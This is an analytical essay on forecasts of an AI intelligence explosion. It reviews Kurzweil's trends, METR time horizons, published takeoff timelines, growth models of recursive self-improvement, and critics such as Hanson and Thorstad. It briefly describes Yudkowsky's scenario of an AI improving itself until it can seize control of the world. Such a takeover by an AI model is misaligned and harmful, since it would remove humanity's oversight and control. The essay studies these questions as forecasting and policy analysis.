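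In the essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly objected that an exponential curve has no special moment because it has the same shape everywhere. People at any point on it see a flat past and a steep future, so the singularity always looks close. Kurzweil agreed that the curve was smooth but thought it could still reach levels that transform the world. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million to 20 million, with enormous consequences, though the two doublings look identical on a logarithmic chart.

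Kurzweil's answer works if something outside the curve sets the level that matters, as the height of a dam determines when a steadily rising lake will overflow. The estimate for the brain sets such a level for the 2029 date. The 2045 date depends on a ratio of a billion to one, but Kurzweil could as easily have chosen a million to one, which would have made the singularity about ten doublings earlier.

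### Whether exponential growth lasts

Real-world growth usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then levels off as something it depends on runs out. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which the number of splitting atoms doubles repeatedly until the fuel runs out or the blast scatters it.

Bess also argues that Kurzweil's law leads to an absurd result. He reads Kurzweil as saying that technical change equal to the whole twentieth century's will take 14 years, then 7, then 3.5, and so on, until within three decades it takes about eight hours. But Kurzweil's law does not imply that sequence. Kurzweil has the pace of progress doubling every ten years. At that rate, if each step is equal to twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, the first four steps take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years.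 The intervals shrink more and more slowly and never reach eight hours in this century. The chain reaction argument is stronger, although a bomb releases a great deal of energy before its fuel runs out.

When *The Singularity Is Near* came out, Moore's law seemed to be approaching a limit of this kind. In a 2005 review, reprinted in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the Australian economist John Quiggin noted that transistors were on course to become smaller than atoms within about 15 years. The industry had plans for two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain in computing power. Kurzweil replied to such worries that a series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth, because a new technology takes over when the old one is exhausted. Transistors had replaced vacuum tubes in this way, and integrated circuits had replaced separate transistors.

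Later events have largely supported that reply. Individual processors stopped getting much faster around the time Quiggin wrote, and they gave way to chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, which happen to suit neural networks. But past replacements don't guarantee that another will come. Kurzweil himself told Kelly that a forecaster may extend a trend only after checking that technologies to continue it are available and "will not saturate". Chip makers also had to put more and more research into each doubling.

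Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software half of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level AI required a deep scientific understanding of how people think, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. Allen and Greaves expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

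Kurzweil replied, as he already had to Kelly, that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. The genome contains the design, and without its repetitions it comes to between 30 and 100 million bytes. The design is therefore short, but it could still take a very long time to understand. The dispute about brains has since become largely irrelevant, because developers built today's systems by training large networks without first explaining human thought. Kurzweil's method of reaching 2029 was therefore wrong too, even if the date turns out to be accurate. Allen and Greaves's general point could still apply to AI research, if each improvement takes more work than the last.

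### METR's time horizon

Current forecasters mostly start from what AI systems can do. The trend they cite most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

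METR records how long skilled professionals take to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has a model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person. A model with a two-hour horizon also fails at many shorter tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

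Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, lists the best model's horizon as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that horizons have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024.

The 12-hour figure belongs to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so this figure is a safer starting point than a newer and higher one. The horizon would have to double 3.8 times from 12 hours to reach tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours), and 7.4 times to reach those that take a working year (about 2,000 hours).

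| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | Summer 2028 |

The starting figure is very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, those limits put the year-long task between October 2027 and December 2028. The date depends even more on whether the forecast uses the long-run trend or the recent one.

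ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent however he treated errors in the human completion times, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks of 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth was easier to achieve than the chart suggests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially.

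METR does not fit an S-curve to the horizons because it sees no sign of growth slowing. It adds that a fit to the early part of an S-curve is nearly worthless, since tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. Neither critics nor forecasters can therefore use the data to show whether a ceiling is near or far off.

### From tests to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. People doing real jobs rely on knowledge of earlier decisions, deal with colleagues, and often have no clear test of success. METR compares the times people take on its tasks to those of a newly hired contractor, and has found that models do worse when people judge their work as a whole.

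Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference by converting models' scores on a general index of ability into METR-style horizons and comparing these with horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the index implied a horizon of nearly 27 hours, while his central estimate from OpenAI's work was about 12 minutes.

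The same company's results look much better when the required success rate is lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. An 80 per cent horizon is a harsh measure of real work, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible or badly described, even a perfect worker would have a horizon near zero. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

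### Current forecasts

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. They later moved their dates back. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50 per cent chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

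In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher that year if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. They were right to revise their forecast after such a surprise, but a model that failed so soon is a weak basis for naming a particular year.

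Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He thought most AI progress came from methodical engineering, such as enlarging a system, finding what breaks and fixing it. Models already do much of this work. On one Anthropic test, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Clark doubted that AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but thought it could still improve itself without them, though more slowly.

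Companies have set target dates too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the goal for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company says it has already built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks current models are still worse than people at almost everything, but that AI especially good at machine-learning research could make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. He thinks this could produce systems that are as general in their abilities as people and on course to overtake them at everything.

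These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because they are for different stages of a takeoff. Clark's self-building system and the Superhuman AI Researcher belong near the start, and Patel's superintelligence comes at the end, so someone could accept both Clark's date of 2028 and Patel's of 2030.

Quiggin gives no date. In the introduction he added in November 2026, he considers it possible that superintelligent agents will take over the economy, but finds it somewhat more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. He says nobody can be sure. His 2005 review similarly observed that people who spent their days online felt that technology was advancing rapidly, while the average American's commute was getting slower.

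### The record

Early forecasters of machine intelligence were too optimistic, and Good's guess of 1978 was decades too early. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18.

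Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters expected the 80 per cent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of the year, but it did so in April. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes solution came 28 years earlier. By Todd's account, events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts.

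The Forecasting Research Institute also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that score in July 2025.

Epoch AI checked forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecast was close on most of them. Forecasters expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7. They underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought an eight-hour horizon by that month was plausible. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon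 of little more than two hours.

People were also overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90 per cent confident would contain the correct answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

### Why good forecasts of ability do not confirm an explosion

People who expected rapid progress in AI have been right more often than their critics. Williams separates the direction of a forecast from its speed and scale. These forecasters were right about the direction, and often about the speed so far. But an intelligence explosion is a further claim, which their record does not test.

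Suppose an observer gives a 20 per cent chance to an explosion in 2028 and an 80 per cent chance to steady growth at the recent rate. Both possibilities imply a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, so when METR reports that figure, the observer should still give the explosion a 20 per cent chance. The same is true of FrontierMath scores and even of the record of *AI 2027*, which so far covers only the years before its forecast takeoff.

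Doubling times that kept shrinking without more staff or chips would be better evidence of a feedback loop. Doubling times have shrunk since 2024, but in the same period developers began training models much more heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where that kind of training works best. A one-off gain from a new training method would look much the same on the chart as the start of a feedback loop.

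In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked forecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. Superforecasters had badly underestimated AI's abilities before, so 8 per cent was probably too low, but their errors about mathematics contests are not enough to work out by how much. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, so people can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still judge its consequences well.

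The objections to extending trends mostly affect when a takeoff starts and how far it goes. An S-curve limits how far it goes, and would prevent a takeoff only if it levelled off before machines could do AI research. The complexity brake, if it applies to AI research, delays the start and slows the rise. If real work stays 33 times harder than the tests suggest, models need five more doublings, which delays a forecast by about a year and a half at the recent pace or three years at the older one. Naam thinks the gap is widening. If so, the delay will keep growing, and no date taken from the benchmark trend can be trusted.

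## The feedback argument for a fast takeoff

Trends in test scores cannot establish whether AI research would speed itself up, so the case for a fast takeoff depends on how strongly better AI would improve AI research.

### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

Chalmers restated Good's argument in 2010 as a set of premises, so that critics could see which step they had to deny. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ as one more intelligent than any person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

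1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long. He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise, meaning that a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could still stop the process. He takes "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. His argument could therefore be sound even if takeoff were slow.

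For the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how engineers build the first AI, because some methods cannot be extended. For example, people make human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at having children does not make the children cleverer. Machine learning can be extended, because developers who have trained one system can improve the learning method or train for longer.

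The third premise is Good's argument that each machine could design a better one. It leads to superintelligence only if each gain in ability yields a proportionate or larger gain in the ability to design the next system, an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as capable as the starting point. But Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case, capability would never rise more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations followed.

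Chalmers also points out that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Testing it therefore requires a quantity with definite units.

### From the argument to an equation

Recent work mostly uses algorithmic efficiency as that quantity. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026. On that measure, efficiency doubled roughly every nine months.

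The usual model of how efficiency grows comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. It offered an explanation of why economic growth had stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers kept rising. For AI, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- **A** is algorithmic efficiency, and **dA/dt** is the rate at which it improves.
- **L** is research labour, the number of researchers at work.
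- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones expected it to be lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
- **β** (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. If it is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep doubling efficiency at regular intervals. If it is above 0, each doubling takes them longer than the one before.

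With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, progress slows down. But suppose that AI does all the research and that a company has a fixed amount of compute, C. Whenever its systems become more efficient, each copy needs less computing, so the company can run more of them. Research labour is then compute times efficiency, or L = C × A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

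Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is a constant times A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. Economists usually express this condition as r > 1, where r is the returns to research effort and equals λ/β.

In the original equation, if research effort grows steadily for long enough, efficiency doubles r times whenever effort doubles. Once AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort, and that is enough for r more doublings. When r is above 1, each doubling therefore provides more than enough extra effort to pay for the next. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 in either case, but the other values differ.)

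### Two worked cases

Suppose a company's compute stays fixed and its first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes four months. Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.4, so that r is 1.5. After the first doubling, improvements are harder to find, and the same number of researchers would need 32 per cent longer to double efficiency again. But the company now has twice as many researchers, who together make progress 1.52 times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 1.32 ÷ 1.52, or 0.87, times as long, which is about three and a half months.

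The doublings take 4 months, then 3.5, 3.0, 2.6 and so on, and all of them together take only about 31 months. The equation must stop holding before those 31 months are up, if only because some research steps take a minimum time.

Now let β be 0.8, so that r is 0.75. After each doubling, the same number of researchers would take 74 per cent longer to produce the next one. Having twice as many researchers makes up for only part of this, so each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. The table compares these cases with one in which r is exactly 1.

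| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | Same length | 15% longer |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 23 months | 40 months | 6.7 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 29 months | 6.7 years | 34 years |

The value of r matters more the longer the process runs. Even when r is below 1, efficiency rises a thousandfold in less than seven years, so progress that slows over time could still transform AI.

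The model assumes that AI researchers grow in number but never become cleverer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion" and suggests that it may be a lower bound on what would happen, since the AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence. Greater intelligence might help a great deal, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. But the model also omits any inputs other than labour that research might need, such as extra compute for experiments, so its results could equally be too high.

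Cunningham and colleagues note that full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck can outweigh the feedback. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is therefore too strong.

### How likely, how fast and how large

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed hardware stays fixed and only software improves. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can start using better software almost at once.

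Proponents of the feedback argument expect progress to jump as soon as AI can do all AI research. A company with enough compute to train a leading model can then use that compute to run many copies of it, perhaps equal to millions of excellent researchers. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guessed that the extra researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

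After the jump, r determines whether progress keeps speeding up. Eth and Davidson first estimated r at about 1 to 4 from the record of human research, then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had benefited from growing compute. They concluded that a software explosion was "at least decently likely" if nobody acted to prevent it, but that nobody could be confident either way.

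They also worked out how fast software would improve under different values of r if the first doubling took a month. With r at 3, the fifth doubling would take less than five days. With r at 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. They thought the best AI systems were already improving at about that rate from better software, better chips and more spending combined.

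The size of an explosion depends on how far software can still improve. There is a limit to what software can do on a fixed amount of hardware, and r must fall to zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson saw no reason to think the limit lies just above human ability. Humans were only the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and developers will probably train the first automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood. If a brain can learn as much with less computation, training methods can become much more efficient.

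Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the size of the acceleration in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model needs values for the initial jump in pace, for r, and for the distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. They measured a year of progress at the recent rate, including the gains from growing compute. The inputs are largely informed guesses, so the percentages mainly reflect the two researchers' beliefs.

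The newest estimate comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They first estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In a set of AI research tests, models used about half a million tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and they allow for a range from 2 million to 200 million. They assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models.

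They average estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. This holds only if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appears. The estimate of r is also uncertain, and for two of the three areas the plausible range extends below 1.

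The result also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Jones expected extra researchers to get in each other's way. With the same r, the tenfold pace arrives after 23 months if λ is 1, and after 37 months if λ is 0.6, as in the worked cases. The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because all the later ones scale with it. Starting from the nine months implied by the GPT-2 figures would double the wait. However, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out the initial jump from adding millions of researchers. If that jump cut the first doubling to six weeks, the wait would fall from 17 months to less than six.

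Depending on these assumptions, the same value of r can mean a wait of under six months or more than six years. An r above 1 is therefore enough for acceleration in this model but not for a fast takeoff. The three studies are also not independent, since Davidson is an author of all three and Eth of two.

### Whether one project could pull away

If progress does accelerate, it might do so throughout the AI industry, or one project might leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) summarizes it, an AI improves itself until it can take over the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought the change would resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions,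 with many people improving many technologies over a long period.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, Hanson wrote, but such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

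Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team developed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and stunned an audience of computer professionals with them in 1968. Yet the tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

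Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and saw no reason why AI systems would build on their successes any more than human teams do.

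The model helps explain Yudkowsky's point. Engelbart's tools helped his colleagues write and share documents, but the people inventing the next tools were no smarter or more numerous than before, so a large rise in A produced only a small rise in L. An AI company that doubles its efficiency doubles its research staff. If Chan and colleagues are right about the numbers, the company could also have the large community Hanson describes inside its own data centres, making the thousands of small discoveries that Engelbart's team could not.

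Hanson's case is stronger on leaks. He listed things that keep competitors close together, including shared standards and information about what rivals are doing. These have worked well so far. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best private ones.

A four-month lead would matter much more during an explosion. At the current pace in their calculation, it amounts to slightly less than one doubling of efficiency. At ten times that pace, it amounts to about nine, which makes the leader nearly 500 times as efficient as its rival. Hanson's argument is therefore a better reason to expect several projects to enter a takeoff close together than to expect them to finish close together. It gives no reason to expect a later start, and it gives reason to expect a slower rise only if projects depend on discoveries made elsewhere.

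### Whether weaker systems come first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a more gradual rise in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build AI that is fairly good at improving AI before anybody builds AI that is superb at it. In his view, the weaker system will already be speeding up research and transforming the world when the superb one arrives, so the superb one will add less.

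In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano proposes calling a takeoff slow if the economy doubles within some four-year period before it doubles within any one-year period. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. AI would also have large effects sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because powerful but imperfect systems would come first.

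Human evolution seems to be a counterexample. Chimpanzees are closely related to humans and have brains of a similar design, but they have no cities or universities. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so the ability to do these things could appear suddenly once selection began to favour it. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, and they have good reason to look for a weaker version that works.

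A smooth improvement can still have an abrupt effect if it crosses a threshold. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by piling up layers of uranium and graphite. Each layer slightly raised the average number of new fissions that one fission caused. While this number was below 1, the reaction died away, but once it passed 1, the reaction grew on its own. AI research might similarly get only modest help from AI until machines can do nearly all of it, and then accelerate sharply.

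Events so far support Christiano's view of the order, since companies are already using AI systems that are far from superintelligent to build their successors. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. But if the share keeps rising at anything like that rate, the period in which weaker systems do part of the work could be short.

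Christiano's argument makes it more likely that people will see a takeoff coming, but it does not rule out a fast one. In the worked case where r is 1.5, efficiency never jumps, but it takes 23 months to rise a thousandfold and then less than six months to rise another thousandfold.

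## Ideas get harder to find

Researchers in any field tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. If the same is true of AI, the gains from machines improving machines may shrink until the process stops. The Jones equation represents this effect with β but does not specify its size.

### More researchers for the same progress

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured the effect in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending.

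Their best-known case is Moore's law. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, the number of researchers working to raise yields of corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton also grew between three- and 25-fold over roughly half a century, depending on the crop, yet yields did not grow any faster.

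In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites a 2012 study of drug development by Jack Scannell and colleagues. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one.

### Thorstad's five arguments

Thorstad accepts that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level. But he gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

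Thorstad first argues that growth at an ever-rising rate is so unusual that people should think it unlikely until they see excellent evidence. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100. He is right that growth rates rarely keep rising, but steady exponential growth can last a long time in computing. By his own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022.

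His second argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are warier and live deeper. He accepts that machines can master a large body of knowledge more easily than people, which removes one cause of falling productivity. But he thinks the main cause lies in the problems themselves, so it will affect any researcher, human or machine. Even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

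Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole program will never run more than ten times faster. Self-improvement has many necessary steps, and one that is hard to speed up could limit the whole process.

His fourth argument concerns physical limits. Chips overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. These are good reasons to expect slower progress in hardware, but weaker reasons to doubt a software explosion, which needs no new chips.

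Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. This result depends partly on the scale used. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, every 400-point advantage multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. This objection does not apply to weather prediction. But the feedback argument can also work if AI researchers become more numerous rather than cleverer.

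### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also responds to philosophers who have defended the singularity. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this single example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is not evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have done his work.

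In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treats the speed at which an AI's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. An intelligence explosion therefore needs a long period of great effort and low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggests several ways in which recalcitrance might be low. For example, engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer might quickly find ways to simplify the copy, and an AI trained on a small collection of texts might improve greatly by reading the whole Library of Congress.

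Thorstad finds such stories plausible but thinks Bostrom reads too much into them, because they don't show that the gains would continue. He thinks Bostrom's other reasons are restatements of the hope for an explosion or misreadings of past trends.

These criticisms are largely sound. Developers have since trained their models on far more text than a library holds, a gain they can make only once. But Thorstad claims only that the defenders have not met their burden of proof. He also accepts that falling productivity may not matter much to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Such research could still produce machines that do AI research better than any person.

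### Whether the workforce can keep up

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that research productivity falls. This decline prevents an explosion only if the research workforce grows too slowly to make up for it. In their earlier working paper, Bloom and colleagues attributed continued exponential growth to large increases in research effort that had offset the decline.

Moore's law is the standard example of diminishing returns. Over 43 years, the number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors, which makes r about 5. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply, even though each researcher was achieving less and less.

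That did not happen, because people did the research, and the industry took four decades to multiply its research workforce by 18. If a company had fully automated its research and its software became twice as efficient every six months, the pace Eth and Davidson estimated for 2025, it could achieve the same increase in about two years without buying more chips.

Chips may be an unusually favourable case. Crop yields grew only a few-fold while research on them grew three- to 25-fold, so r was much lower for crops. Bloom and colleagues also measured research effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower if only the number of researchers grows.

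### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. In the Jones equation, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to L^λ ÷ A^β. It can stay steady only if the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, which means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. It follows that:

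r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, which makes r exactly 1. To calculate the growth in effort, they weight the growth of staff and compute by the share of spending on each. But the estimates of efficiency growth they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for basic training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples annually, r ranges from about 0.4 to 2.1 across these estimates.

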